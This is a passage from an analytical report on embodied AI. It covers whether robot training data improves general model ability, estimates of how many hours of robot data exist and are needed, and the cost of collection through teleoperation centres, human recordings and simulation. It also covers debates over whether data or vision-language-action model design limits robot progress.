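The effect might also run the other way, with general ability making a better robot controller. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM4VLA*, tested this at Tsinghua and Alibaba, with Lin among the co-authors. They turned nine VLMs into vision-language-action models (VLAs), which output robot movements. To keep the comparison fair, they added the same small component to each, amounting to less than 1% of the model, and trained them all in the same way on the same robot data. They then tested the results on three simulated benchmarks. Four of the nine show the pattern:

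| VLM | Parameters in the robot model | Calvin (tasks completed out of 5) | SimplerEnv (success) | Libero (success) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kosmos-2 | 1.7 billion | 3.10 | 60.4% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 2.1 billion | 4.14 | 49.0% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8.8 billion | 4.04 | 58.3% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 31.1 billion | 4.08 | 44.8% | 46.8% |

On the Calvin benchmark, VLMs that were better at answering general questions about images also made better controllers. Zhang and colleagues found no apparent correlation on the other two benchmarks. Kosmos-2, the smallest of the nine VLMs, did best on SimplerEnv and came a close second on Libero.

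General training still mattered a great deal. Models that began without any did disastrously on Calvin and SimplerEnv. *VLA-0* (2025) also supports its value, finding that an ordinary VLM that writes robot movements as whole numbers in text can beat specialised methods that learn from scratch. So pictures and text from the web do teach a model something useful for controlling robots, but a better score on general tests doesn't reliably mean better control.

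Zhang and colleagues also gave some VLMs extra training on tasks related to robots, such as pointing at locations, judging distances and answering questions about robot recordings. The VLMs got better at these tasks, in one case improving the score on the matching test by 60%. But none of the resulting robot controllers beat the original, and most were slightly worse, which suggests that controlling a robot is a different skill from describing what it should do.

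The VLMs in that study were small, and a much stronger general model has since done well. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in late 2026 and tested it on RoboDojo, a benchmark in which a model controls a simulated two-armed robot. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* gives its results alongside scores on a coding benchmark:

| Model | FrontierSWE v2 (coding) | RoboDojo (robot control) |
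| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.3% | 27.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.5% | 29.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 69.9% | 64.9% |

Fable 5.2 beat most systems built specifically to control robots, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that general models have reached a limit in the physical domain. But the table also supports Zhang and colleagues' view that scores on digital tasks are a poor guide to robot control. Astra beat Fable 5.1 by nine points at coding but by only two with the robot, while Fable 5.2 beat Astra by four points at coding and by 35 with the robot.

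The difference may therefore have come from something other than general ability, possibly training on robot tasks. Anthropic said in its announcement, quoted in thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, that the model improved even on robotics tasks it wasn't explicitly trained on, but this doesn't rule out training on other robotics tasks. The RoboDojo figures are also the company's own.

None of these studies tests whether robot data improves general reasoning, which is what supporters of embodiment most need to show. The few hints are discouraging. In *VLM4VLA*, the extra training did least harm when the researchers mixed in general questions, which suggests that training narrowly on robot material can erode other abilities. Lin also remarked that models often get "dumber" when developers add vision. But *VLM4VLA* measured only robot control, and Lin was talking about images. A large and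 varied supply of robot data might still improve reasoning, or it might have no effect.

### Why a failed grasp proves little

A model can fail to control a robot for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. Zhang and colleagues kept the image-processing part of a Qwen model unchanged during robot training, and success on SimplerEnv fell from 46.8% to 25.5%, even though the language part, which does most of the reasoning, could still learn. The drop seems to occur because a model trained to answer questions about pictures doesn't pick out the visual details it needs to guide an arm. When the researchers trained the image part of another Qwen model to predict real robot movements before fixing it in place, success rose from 27.6% to 45.7%.

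Their controllers also had very limited input. Each received one small image at a time, with no touch data and no information about the arm's position. None of the six Qwen models stacked one cube on another in SimplerEnv, but a person with numb hands who could see only a series of small photographs would probably fail too.

High scores on digital tests are equally weak evidence of physical understanding. In the block experiment, a model with a nearly perfect score could not handle the same problem over longer distances. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues could also read a tower's stability from the model's internal activity before they had trained it. They suspect that a few pixels along the middle of the picture are enough to reveal the answer, so a model could learn to judge those towers without learning anything about balance. Astra is a more striking example, since it scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3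 in the more helpful harness but only 29.8% on RoboDojo.

### An experiment that would separate the views

A better test would start with several identical copies of one capable model and give each the same amount of further training, but with different experience:

1. The reader learns from more text and video.
2. The programmer writes and runs software, and learns from the results.
3. The robot operator controls many physical robots, and learns from what happens.
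4. The passenger receives everything that the operator's robots sensed and did, but never chooses an action.

The passenger serves the same purpose as the passive kitten in Held and Hein's carousel experiment. Without the passenger, nobody could tell whether the operator benefited from acting or just from seeing data that the others lacked.

The researchers would then test all four copies on new tasks that involve no robots. These might include finding the cause of a factory fault from written reports, planning a drug trial, giving directions from a map, solving unfamiliar mathematics problems and learning new games. They should also test robot control, to make sure that the operator had learned something.

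If the operator did best on the non-robotic tasks, Zhu and Zhang Bo would have strong evidence for their view. If the operator and passenger did equally well and beat the other two, physical data would matter, but an AI would not have to collect it through its own body. If the programmer matched the operator and both beat the reader and the passenger, the benefit would come from acting and seeing the result, whether or not the action was physical. If the operator did better only on the robotic tasks, the results would support Liang's plan to leave embodiment until later.

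One round of training could show only that physical experience helps or doesn't help. To look for a limit, the researchers would have to repeat the experiment with increasing amounts of training and see how the error falls. It often follows a curve of roughly this form:

E(N) = L + k · N^(−α)

N is the amount of training, k and α describe how fast the error falls, and L is the error that would remain after unlimited training. The claim that AI without a body has reached a limit means that L stays above the human error rate for the reader and the programmer, but not for the operator. Estimating L requires results over a very wide range of N, because slow improvement can look like a stall for a long time. Even a clear plateau would show a limit only for the training methods tested, and someone might later find a better method that also needs no body.

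The operator's experience would be by far the hardest to supply, because it has to come from real robots.

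## How much robot data exists, how much is needed and how it is collected

A complete record of a robot at work contains four kinds of information for each moment. If o is what the cameras see, q the position and speed of every joint, f the forces and touch readings, and a the command sent to the motors, a recording with T steps is

(o₁, q₁, f₁, a₁), …, (o_T, q_T, f_T, a_T)

Internet video provides plenty of observations but almost none of the other data that robots learn from. A video of someone picking up an egg shows the fingers closing, but a gentle grip and a firm one can look the same until the shell cracks. The video also lacks the motor commands a robot would need to make the same movement. Much of the most useful evidence, including contact, failure and recovery, "does not exist until a robot or simulator is run", as *Teach and Grow* (2026) puts it. China is building training grounds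 where people and robots produce this data by repeating household and factory tasks (Xinhua, *China rolls out AI "classrooms" to fuel humanoid robot boom*, 2026).

### How much exists

The industry usually measures its data in hours. In March 2026, Wang Xiaogang, a co-founder of SenseTime who chairs Ace Robotics, said the industry had about 100,000 hours of interaction data (Liu, *Android Breakout Moment Could Take Two to 10 Years*). In July, Gasgoo's trade report *Embodied Intelligence Data, How Long Until Supply Is Sufficient?* (2026) put the world's stock of high-quality data at 500,000 hours, a figure from BrainCo, which makes brain-computer interfaces and artificial hands. Both numbers describe early 2026, so growth can't explain the difference.

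Neither source defines what it counts, and individual companies' totals suggest that the definitions matter a lot. Generalist AI, an American company, claims half a million hours of real-world data for its GEN-1 model, which would equal BrainCo's figure for the whole world. Ambi Robotics, which makes parcel-sorting machines, had collected 22 years of robot data by 2025, or about 193,000 hours. This is nearly twice Wang's total for the whole industry. Wang presumably left out data from robots that do one job repeatedly, or didn't know about it.

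In July, Yao Maoqing, a partner at the robot maker AgiBot, said there were several hundred thousand hours of usable, high-quality data from real physical interaction worldwide, according to The Business Times' *From folding clothes to factory work*. Yao also runs Maniformer, an AgiBot subsidiary that sells data. By September, Maniformer claimed to have collected more than a million hours without robots, according to Yicai's *China’s Embodied AI Boom Runs Into Data Quality Bottleneck*. The second figure may be larger because Yao doesn't count recordings made without robots as physical interaction, or because Maniformer grew very fast that summer.

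| Whose data | What the total includes | Hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The industry, according to Wang | "Interaction data" | About 100,000 |
| The world, according to BrainCo | "High-quality" embodied data | 500,000 |
| Ambi Robotics | Sorting machines at work | About 193,000 |
| Robbyant | Training material, including 50,000 hours of human-guided robot movements | 160,000 |
| Spirit AI | Internet video, teleoperation and wearables | Over 200,000 |
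| Maniformer | Recordings made without robots | Over 1 million |

A single total for robot data can mislead because it may combine different kinds of data. Arab News reports that Robbyant, Ant Group's robotics unit, trained a model on 160,000 hours of material, but people guided robots for less than a third of that time. Spirit AI, a Chinese start-up, includes internet video in its total, according to Gasgoo's *The "Data Thirst" of Embodied Intelligence, Is There a Solution?* (2026). Counting internet video would make the world's stock of robot data enormous.

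Researchers without access to a company's private recordings have much less data. *UniWAM* (2026) combines many of the main open datasets, which total about 5,000 hours of robot data and 5,000 hours of human hand data. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists about 10,000 hours of robot data for π0, a leading robot model from the American company Physical Intelligence, and 20,000 hours for another leading model, Ant's LingBot-VLA.

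### How much is needed

Estimates of how much data robots need range from ten million hours to trillions, but they are for different goals. BrainCo puts the minimum for training a general embodied model at ten million hours. Yao thinks practical deployment will take at least tens of millions of hours and perhaps hundreds of millions. Wang estimates that it will take hundreds of millions to reach the "ChatGPT moment", when robots can reliably follow instructions in unfamiliar places. The Economist's *China is spending big on training thousands of expensive but dim humanoid robots* cites "one estimate" of 100 million hours for a robot that can do a wide variety of daily tasks, but doesn't name the source. Zhao Xiang, a co-founder of the simulation company Motviz, told Emirates247's *China Bets On 'Data Farms' To Win Humanoid Robot Race* (2026) that a breakthrough might take "hundreds of millions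 or even trillions" of hours.

None of these reports explains how anyone arrived at the threshold. Some of the numbers seem to come from a comparison with language models. Gasgoo equates the 100 trillion tokens (word fragments) used to train a leading model with about ten billion hours of speech, and quotes Yao as saying that physical AI has one-twenty-thousandth as much data as language models. One-twenty-thousandth of ten billion hours is 500,000 hours, exactly BrainCo's estimate of the stock. The match may be a coincidence, but Yao's ratio and BrainCo's estimate could easily come from the same calculation, in which case they don't confirm each other.

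The comparison also depends heavily on the unit. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) uses tokens, and estimates that Open X-Embodiment, a large pooled collection of robot recordings, is about 1/200,000 the size of a language model's training text. It isn't obvious how to compare an hour of speech with an hour of folding towels. Video of the folding contains far more raw data, since every frame has many pixels, but most frames are nearly identical to the one before.

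The people giving these estimates also have products to sell. Yao sells data, Zhao sells simulation, and Wang expects new collection methods at SenseTime to help supply the missing hours. They may still be right, but without measurements to support it, "ten million hours" is better read as a guess at the order of magnitude. A well-supported threshold would specify the robot, the tasks and the required success rate, and extrapolate from experiments on how performance improves with data.

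### The "100,000-year data gap"

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, made the best-known estimate of the shortage. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (2025), he calculates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset he knew of contained about one year of recordings, which people had collected in under a year. At that rate, he writes, collecting a ChatGPT-sized dataset for a robot would take 100,000 years.

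In hours, the gap is

100,000 years × 8,766 hours per year ≈ 877 million hours

which is close to the higher Chinese estimates of the need.

Reasonable-looking estimates of the reading time differ by a factor of 100, depending on their inputs. *The Scale of Robot Training* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2026) assumes trillions of tokens and a reading speed of 300 words a minute, and gets 100 million hours. It converts this to 20,000 years, though reading 24 hours a day would take about 11,400. Gasgoo's ten billion hours of speech would last 1.1 million years on the same 24-hour basis.

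Goldberg also assumes that a robot needs as many hours of data as a chatbot. Measuring how long people take to read the internet can't show whether this is true. In a UC Berkeley News interview that appears in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), he said a robot would need much more, because training one is more complex. But it might need less, because a robot model can start from a vision-language model that can already recognize a towel and interpret the word "fold".

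The assumption that robot data is collected at a constant rate is out of date. Wuhan's training centre alone reports about 100 usable hours a day, or just over four years of data per year. If 53 centres matched it, they would collect about 221 years of data annually and close Goldberg's gap in roughly 450 years instead of 100,000. That is still far too slow to be practical, but it shows that the 100,000-year figure is a poor guide to timelines. *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, a post on the blog itcanthink, similarly replies that larger robot fleets and simulation would shorten the wait.

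Goldberg uses the 100,000-year date, which he doesn't believe, to argue that companies should use conventional engineering to put robots to work and let them collect data on the job. He co-founded Ambi Robotics, which does this, so he too has a commercial interest in the answer.

### Teleoperation and the training centres

Companies have several ways of collecting the missing data, and none of them gets everything cheaply.

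| Method | Movement | Force and touch | Robot's motor commands |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teleoperation | The robot's own | Joint forces, but touch only with extra sensors | Yes |
| Handheld gripper | The gripper's | Only with extra sensors | No |
| Gloves and other wearables | The person's | Sometimes | No |
| Egocentric video | Software has to estimate it | No | No |
| Simulation | Exact | Calculated | Yes |
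| World model | Generated | Rarely | Sometimes |
| Working robots | The robot's own | Joint forces, but touch only with extra sensors | Yes |

In teleoperation, a person controls a robot remotely while the robot records what it sees and does. The operator usually wears a headset and holds controllers, or moves a second arm that the robot copies. Some systems also send forces back to the operator. At a Shanghai exhibition in July 2026, Agile Robots showed an arm that lets its operator feel contact and friction.

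This data transfers best, because the robot that will use it has already made the movements. But each hour of data takes at least an hour of somebody's time, and usually much more. At the Hubei Humanoid Robot Innovation Center in Wuhan, 70 trainers work eight-hour shifts with 46 robots. If they all work the same day, they put in 560 hours to collect about 100 hours of usable data, or just over two hours per robot. Other employees then label every few seconds of the video with phrases such as "extend arm".

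The Economist describes a similar loss at the centre's coffee station, where eight hours of pouring produce three hours of useful data. Mistakes spoil most of the rest. The worst figures come from Liuzhou in southern China, where a novice might get one usable movement in 300 attempts and an experienced trainer one in 50, according to Reuters in *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job* (2026).

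China's largest centre, in Beijing's Shijingshan district, claims a pass rate of 99% for individual collection tasks. This is hard to compare with Liuzhou's figures, because the centre may count only the attempts that trainers choose to submit. Its total output is more informative. The technical director of Leju Robotics, which part-owns the centre, told People's Daily that one robot can generate about four hours of data a day (*China's humanoid robot training centers multiply as sector gains momentum*). At that rate, 100 robots working 250 days a year would generate 100,000 hours. The centre's general manager reports 29,000. The centre has nearly 200 trainers, according to Hou (2026), in *DO ANDROIDS DREAM OF DOMESTIC FEATS?*, so a staff shortage probably doesn't explain the gap.

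Cost estimates are less certain. The widely repeated figure of 500 to 700 yuan an hour comes from The Economist, which attributes it to Corey Chan of the bank HSBC. An earlier version of the article, *China will struggle to make money from humanoid robots*, gives the cost before explaining that only three hours in eight are useful, so the figure could equally mean an hour of work or a usable hour. The later version gives the cost after that explanation and adds "thus", which suggests a price per usable hour. If Chan meant an hour of work, a usable hour costs about 1,600 yuan at the middle of his range.

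The higher figure is plausible. Wuhan's facility cost 200 million yuan. Spread over five years at 36,500 usable hours a year, that adds about 1,100 yuan to the cost of each hour, excluding wages. The amount would be lower if the facility lasted longer or its robots were used more.

The state pays for much of the data collection. Around four-fifths of the centres have state backing, according to The Economist, and local governments often buy the robots and sell the data back to companies. By some estimates, up to 70% of the humanoids made in China in the first half of 2026 went to these centres. Staff at Liuzhou told Reuters that their centre depends on subsidies and has no clear path to profit, because it is expensive to run and buyers pay little for the data.

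Officials may therefore want training centres partly because the centres create demand for local robots. An industry insider told Gasgoo that government help encourages companies to build centres full of teleoperated robots rather than develop cheaper methods of collecting data. The boom in centres is good evidence that the industry wants data, but it only weakly supports the view that teleoperation is the best way to get it.

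### Data from people instead of robots

The cheaper methods mostly don't use a robot. With a Universal Manipulation Interface (UMI), a person carries a handheld gripper with a camera attached. The device records video, how the gripper moves and when it closes. Some versions, such as Xense Robotics' XTac UMI G1, also record touch. Because the gripper resembles a robot's, the data avoids some of the mismatch between human fingers and mechanical ones. But it can't show whether a particular robot could have followed the same path without hitting a joint limit or falling over.

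The Standard's *China's embodied AI boom fuels demand for human collected training data* found companies advertising for UMI collectors at around 20 yuan an hour or 200 yuan a day. The equipment is also cheap. *Twenty Thousand Hours Without a Robot* prices the parts for one wearable exoskeleton at about $600, compared with $40,000 to $60,000 for a teleoperation station. Collectors can also take the equipment into real kitchens, so there is no need to build mock ones.

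The Chinese company Noematrix says it has recorded over 100,000 hours in homes across 47 cities with a system of this kind. That shows that collection can grow quickly, but not how well a robot learns from the recordings. Noematrix also still uses teleoperation because it considers the data it produces better for training.

Gloves, wristbands and motion-capture suits collect data from the wearer's body. One glove at the Shanghai exhibition measured 20 joint angles in the hand, while a wristband picked up electrical signals from the forearm muscles. Ace Robotics uses wearable sensors to record workers' movements and grip forces in shops and hotels. Such sensors capture some of the force information that video lacks, but software must still translate a five-fingered grip into commands for a robot hand that may have three fingers and different joints.

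Egocentric video, shot from the wearer's viewpoint, requires only a head-mounted camera. Spirit AI has hired around 1,000 people to record everyday and industrial activities. If each of them produced four usable hours a day for 250 days, they would record a million hours a year, more than half of what 53 centres like Wuhan's would produce. The online retailer JD.com plans to gather ten million hours of human video in two years with help from over 100,000 employees and up to 500,000 other people, an average of about 17 hours per person.

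The object often hides a finger from the camera. Software can estimate three-dimensional movement from the picture, but Goldberg considers precise estimation one of the great unsolved problems of computer vision. People also have to label the useful parts, which adds to the cost.

Evidence that skills transfer from human video to robots is mixed but growing. *RoboVQA* (2023) compared a model trained on 500,000 question-and-answer examples from robot video with one trained on half robot and half human examples. On questions about robot video, their error rates were almost identical, at 62.7% and 62.4%. On human video, the model trained on mixed data did much better, with an error rate of 53.9% against 67.0%. Replacing half the robot data with human data therefore didn't hurt scene understanding, but the models only answered questions, so the test didn't show whether the same holds for controlling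 a robot.

More recent projects do produce movement. According to *Twenty Thousand Hours Without a Robot*, Nvidia's EgoScale first trains on 20,854 hours of human video, converting wrist and finger movements into a common format. It then trains on a much smaller set of matching human and robot recordings, which connects the human movements to the robot's. *The Data Pyramid in Robotics*, an overview by the investor Wing VC, says that Rhoda AI pretrains on hundreds of millions of internet videos and can adapt to a new robot with as little as 10 to 20 hours of data from that robot.

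If results like these hold up across many tasks, most of the hours of data needn't come from robots. But all these projects still use some robot data. Chelsea Finn, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, said that a model can bridge the gap between human and robot data more easily once its robot data is diverse enough. On that view, human video makes varied robot data more valuable and can't simply replace it.

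### Simulated and generated data

A simulator calculates how a virtual robot and its surroundings move, and can record every position, force and command exactly. The Chinese company Machine Science claims that a data point produced by combining simulation with video costs between 1/20 and 1/200 as much as one produced by traditional methods.

Goldberg says simulation works well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips, but is "notoriously unreliable" for handling objects. This helps explain why humanoids that can dance still have trouble making coffee. A backflip depends mainly on the robot's weight and motors, which engineers can measure, while picking up a glass depends on tiny deformations and on friction that varies across the surface. An error of less than a millimetre can make the robot drop the glass.

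By its own figures, DexForce, which trains robots in computer-generated environments, achieves success rates above 99.9% in certain precision operations and can prepare for some industrial tasks in six to eight hours. But it can get the exact shape of every part from a factory, which isn't possible for the objects in a home. Qi Haozhi, a robotics scientist at Amazon, told KrASIA that synthetic data suits a single basic reaction but not a long task such as making breakfast, because building a rich enough simulation is expensive.

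Developers can use a world model to generate new scenes, such as ones with different lighting or a different cup, instead of building the simulation by hand. The robot maker MagicLab says it collects about 16,000 pieces of data a day and expands them 10,000-fold this way, to 160 million.

Most of those 160 million will be variations on what the company already had. Such variety can teach a robot to ignore the colour of a tablecloth. But a world model has the same limit as Wu Yongming's language models, and can't add facts about friction that were missing from its training data. Its errors can also look convincing on video. The number of generated items is therefore no evidence that robots will improve. To find out, a developer would have to compare real robots trained with and without those items.

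Many developers combine data sources. Luo Zhengyi, a researcher at Nvidia, told KrASIA that his team uses about 50% simulation, 25% internet video, 15% motion capture and 10% high-quality real-world data. The team uses the more expensive data to correct what the cheaper data gets wrong.

### Robots that already have jobs

A parcel-sorting robot records data while it works, and the customer who pays for the sorting covers the cost. The data includes mistakes made in a real workplace and comes from the same machine that will learn from it. By 2025, Ambi's machines had sorted over 100 million packages while collecting 22 years of data. They drop a package a few times an hour, and a person helps.

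Robots must be put to work before they can collect data on the job, and Goldberg points out that general-purpose robots don't exist yet. Most existing robots repeat a narrow job, and ten more years of handling parcels won't teach a robot to change a nappy. He proposes starting with robots that do the same job with varied objects, then moving to related skills.

Robotera, a Chinese humanoid maker, follows a similar plan. Its co-founder Xi Yue told Yicai that a robot should reach 70 out of 100 before it starts work, and can then improve to 90 or higher on the job. Its first logistics robots took several months to improve, and he expects better data to cut this to a few weeks for later robots at similar sites. If that happens, it would be good evidence that robots can use experience from one warehouse in another, but not that they can use it in homes.

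### Bad recordings and incompatible robots

Robot makers told Yicai in September 2026 that the quality of the data they buy is inconsistent. Zhang Yufeng, who runs Unbounded Dynamics, said that collection facilities lack the complexity of real factories and shops. A robot trained on 5,000 recordings of wiping the same table may learn to wipe only that table. Yang Qian of X Square, another robotics company, considers quality more important than diversity or scale.

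Robots also differ physically. A recording of a seven-jointed arm handling a cup shows what happened to the cup, but it doesn't include the motor commands a six-jointed arm would need to do the same. Robots also have cameras in different places and sensors that use different units, and one hand may have touch sensors that another lacks. Wang Xingxing, who founded the robot maker Unitree, said that even 10,000 robots and 10,000 people collecting data might give disappointing results, partly because of differences in hardware and sensors. He would rather use more video and simulation.

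Adding up different companies' hours overstates what any one of them can use, because their data is only partly compatible. Still, Open X-Embodiment combined about 2,000 hours from 21 institutions, after many meetings about data formats. Karl Pertsch, who worked on it, said in IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics* that a robot whose own data contained no Coke cans could pick one up after training on data from other robots that had handled them. Robbyant says it has trained its software on 20 robot configurations from 17 brands. Chinese companies, including Leju, Unitree and Robbyant, have also joined an open dataset project, guided by the industry ministry, that aims to break down the barriers between companies' collections.

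### How long would it take?

The Wuhan centre gives a rough idea of what teleoperation could achieve. At 100 usable hours every day, it would produce 36,500 hours a year. The Economist counts 53 such centres in China, a figure it takes from the consulting firm Interact Analysis. If each matched Wuhan every day of the year, they would produce

53 × 36,500 ≈ 1.9 million hours a year

Ten million hours would then take about five years, and 100 million about 52. At 600 yuan an hour, ten million hours would cost 6 billion yuan, and 100 million 60 billion.

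The count of 53 was probably already out of date when The Economist published it in August 2026. The Business Times, citing the same firm, reports 64 centres in operation at the end of April, and Xinhua reports more than 70 by the end of June, with over 40 more under construction or planned. The centres also differ greatly in size. According to The Economist, around 13,000 robots went to training centres in the first half of 2026. If they were all as productive as Wuhan's, they would change the answer completely.

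| Assumption | Hours a year | Time for 10 million hours | Time for 100 million hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 53 centres, each matching Shijingshan | 1.5 million | 6.5 years | 65 years |
| 53 centres, each matching Wuhan | 1.9 million | 5.2 years | 52 years |
| 70 centres, each matching Wuhan | 2.6 million | 3.9 years | 39 years |
| 13,000 robots, each matching a Wuhan robot | 10.3 million | 1 year | 10 years |

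The last row is almost certainly too optimistic. It would require about 20,000 trainers at Wuhan's staffing level, and a robot in Shijingshan produces only about a third as much as one in Wuhan. But it shows that the 52-year figure depends on data collection staying at a fixed rate, and collection is growing quickly.

Money looks like less of an obstacle than time. Chinese embodied AI companies raised 93.5 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, according to Arab News, so the industry could afford 60 billion yuan for 100 million hours of data at 600 yuan an hour. But if 600 yuan pays for an hour of work and only three-eighths of that hour is usable, the cost rises to 160 billion yuan, which is much harder to justify for a dataset that might be too small or too repetitive.

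Human recordings could change both the cost and the time. Suppose that robots supply 10% of the 100 million hours, about the same ratio as in JD.com's plan, which includes a million hours of robot data alongside the ten million of human video. Suppose also that it takes k hours of human recordings to replace one hour of robot data, and that people earn 20 yuan an hour. The cost in billions of yuan is then

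(10 million × 600 + 90 million × k × 20) / 1 billion = 6 + 1.8k

If one human hour can replace one robot hour (k = 1), the total cost falls from 60 billion yuan to 7.8 billion. The 53 centres could supply the robot share in about five years, and JD.com's 600,000 people could record the rest in 150 hours each. If it takes ten human hours to replace one robot hour (k = 10), the total is 24 billion yuan and each person would have to record for 1,500 hours, most of a working year. At k = 30, the saving disappears. These figures assume that a human hour costs 20 yuan, which excludes devices, labelling and wasted recordings. If those tripled the cost to 60 yuan, the saving would disappear at k = 10.

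Nobody knows k, and it probably varies by skill. The *RoboVQA* result suggests that it can be close to 1 for recognising what is happening in a scene. Ordinary video may never be enough for judging how hard to grip an egg, because it doesn't record force. A glove that measures pressure might provide that data, at a higher price.

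## Whether data or model design holds robots back

Even cheap robot data is worth collecting only if robots' models can learn enough from it. Wang Xingxing, Unitree's founder, doubts that they can. In August 2025, he told the World Robot Conference in Beijing that the industry pays too much attention to data and too little to models. He particularly criticized the vision-language-action model (VLA), the design many robot developers now use.

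### How a VLA turns a sentence into a movement

Most VLAs consist of a vision-language model (VLM) with an extra part that produces movement. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model*, describe Ant Group's LingBot-VLA, which is fairly typical. If someone tells a two-armed robot to put a cup on a shelf, it works roughly like this:

1. Three cameras, one on the head and one on each wrist, take pictures.
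2. The VLM, which has already learned from pictures and text, processes the images together with the instruction.
3. A second network, the "action expert", receives the positions of the robot's joints. It can also use the VLM's processing at every layer.
4. The action expert produces a "chunk" of the next 50 movements. For two seven-jointed arms with a gripper each, a movement is 16 numbers, so a chunk is 800.
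5. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk, takes new pictures and starts again.

The action expert produces the whole chunk at once by starting with random numbers and gradually turning them into a movement, a technique known as flow matching. In training, developers mix a recorded chunk A with random noise ε:

A_s = sA + (1 − s)ε

The mixture changes from pure noise at s = 0 to the recorded movement at s = 1, in the direction A − ε. The network learns to predict this direction from the mixture, the images and the instruction. To produce a movement, the robot starts with fresh noise and changes it in the predicted direction over a few steps. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a VLA from the phone and car maker Xiaomi that uses five steps.

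The model is only learning to do what a human operator did in a similar situation, which is called imitation learning. The basic training doesn't reward the robot for getting the cup onto the shelf or penalise it for dropping the cup.

### Why small mistakes grow

Operators are usually good at the tasks they record, so the recordings mostly show situations that a competent person gets into. If the robot's gripper drifts two centimetres too far left, few recordings may show what to do from there. The robot's next movement is then likely to be worse, which takes it even further from the situations in the recordings.

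Ross and Bagnell proved in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010) that when a robot learns by imitation, its average number of mistakes can grow with the square of the task's length. This is one reason a robot that grasps well can still fail to tidy a room. Suppose the robot has a probability p of making a mistake at each step while it is in familiar situations. If it always recovers immediately, it makes pT mistakes on average in a task of T steps. If every step after the first mistake also goes wrong, the average is about pT²/2. With p = 0.001 and 100 steps, that is 0.1 mistakes with recovery and about 5 without.

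More data would help if it showed the robot how to recover from mistakes, but developers often remove clumsy recordings. Wu and colleagues recorded 150 attempts at each test task and kept the best 130, judged partly on smoothness. This gives the model cleaner examples but probably fewer recoveries.

### Predicting before acting

A controller with a world model can reject a bad movement before making it. In an interview reported in Cheng's *Robotics will not get its "GPT moment" by following LLMs*, Luo Jianlan, chief scientist at the robot maker AgiBot, gives the example of an egg near the edge of a table. A VLA may go straight to a grasp, while a controller with a world model can first compare the predicted results of several movements and avoid one that would sweep the egg off the table, even if the robot has never seen anyone make that mistake. AgiBot and the Shanghai Innovation Institute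 have released a model of this kind, Tau-0-WM.

Wang Xingxing prefers to have a model generate a video of the robot doing the task, which the robot then follows. Unitree has tried this on a real robot. The video provides a plan, but it doesn't necessarily show how the consequences of different movements would compare. Luo thinks a model that only generates future images is of limited use for making decisions, because the robot needs to know how its own action would change the scene.

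Errors build up in world models too. To plan ten steps ahead, the model has to base each prediction on the previous one, so a small early error can make the tenth prediction useless. World models also need a lot of computing power, as Wang acknowledges, and a robot's battery limits how much computing the robot can do on board.

### What Wang Xingxing blamed

Reports of Wang's speech differ on his main complaint. KrASIA's *Unitree’s founder disputes VLA consensus, backs video-trained models for robotics* says he called the VLA "relatively dumb" and saw a lack of data as the main problem. But it also quotes him as saying that people pay too much attention to data and should improve their models' architecture.

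The full speech, translated in Geopolitechs' *Current Robot‘s Embodied AI Remain Inadequate* (2025), is much clearer. "The issue isn't data but models," Wang said. He called VLAs "simplistic", which may be another translation of the Chinese phrase rendered as "relatively dumb", and said they struggle with data from real-world interaction. A translation may not preserve his exact tone, but there is little doubt that he mainly blamed model design.

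Complaints about data and about model design are easy to confuse because they are connected. If a vision-language-action (VLA) model needs a huge amount of data to work well, its developers will run short, and a better design would relieve the shortage. According to KrASIA, Wang suggested that a well-designed model might perform well with a limited amount of high-quality data.

He also criticised reinforcement learning, in which a robot learns by trial and error. He said the robot has to start from scratch for each new task, whereas a language model builds on what it already knows. That would be a serious flaw even if data were plentiful, because what the robot learned about opening drawers wouldn't help it open doors.

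Wang does not completely reject VLAs, and Unitree has experimented with further training on top of them. He said only that the video approach "might" converge faster, and his speech included no experiment comparing the two.

### Cars, shops and human hands

Lang Xianpeng, who ran autonomous driving at the carmaker Li Auto, replied in a post on 10 December 2025. According to Pandaily's *Li Auto SVP Responds to Unitree Founder’s Criticism of VLA Model* (2025), he argued that large-scale real-world data is the decisive factor, and that the architecture matters less than how well it fits the whole system. He said two months of results had proved the VLA to be the best solution for self-driving, supported by data Li Auto gathers from millions of vehicles.

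Two months with one design can't show that it is better than designs the company didn't release. Lang's argument is also much stronger for cars than for household robots. Li Auto's customers produce driving data every day, but there aren't millions of household robots to collect data in the same way. A car needs only a few controls and should avoid contact with objects, while a robot hand has to handle them correctly.

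Even in driving, data alone probably isn't decisive. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) includes research on 500,000 hours of driving in which performance improved steadily with computing power. The best model size grew 1.5 times as fast as the dataset, so adding data without enlarging the model would have wasted some of the data's value.

Luo thinks it is a mistake to look for a single bottleneck. Language models with lower pretraining error are fairly reliably more capable. In robotics, he says, lower error on recorded data shows only that the model fits the recordings better. Real shops contain disturbances and unusual objects that the recordings lack. He also thinks most Chinese teams are fine-tuning open-source models with some teleoperation data rather than truly pretraining robot models.

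His alternative is a loop in which working robots produce data, the data improves the model, and the better model makes it worthwhile to deploy more robots. He predicts that the first 20 convenience stores may require a lot of data, while the hundredth may need almost none. The loop would require good data, models and infrastructure all at once, and he compares it to a barrel that holds only as much as its shortest plank allows.

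Luo won't say how much data a breakthrough requires, because he thinks nobody can calculate it. He says data from 10,000 homes may or may not be enough for a robot to work in all the others. His colleague Yao Maoqing, however, puts the requirement at 100 million hours of data for a basic success rate of 70% to 80% on common tasks, in Gasgoo's *Embodied AI Faces More Than Just a Data Shortage* (2026).

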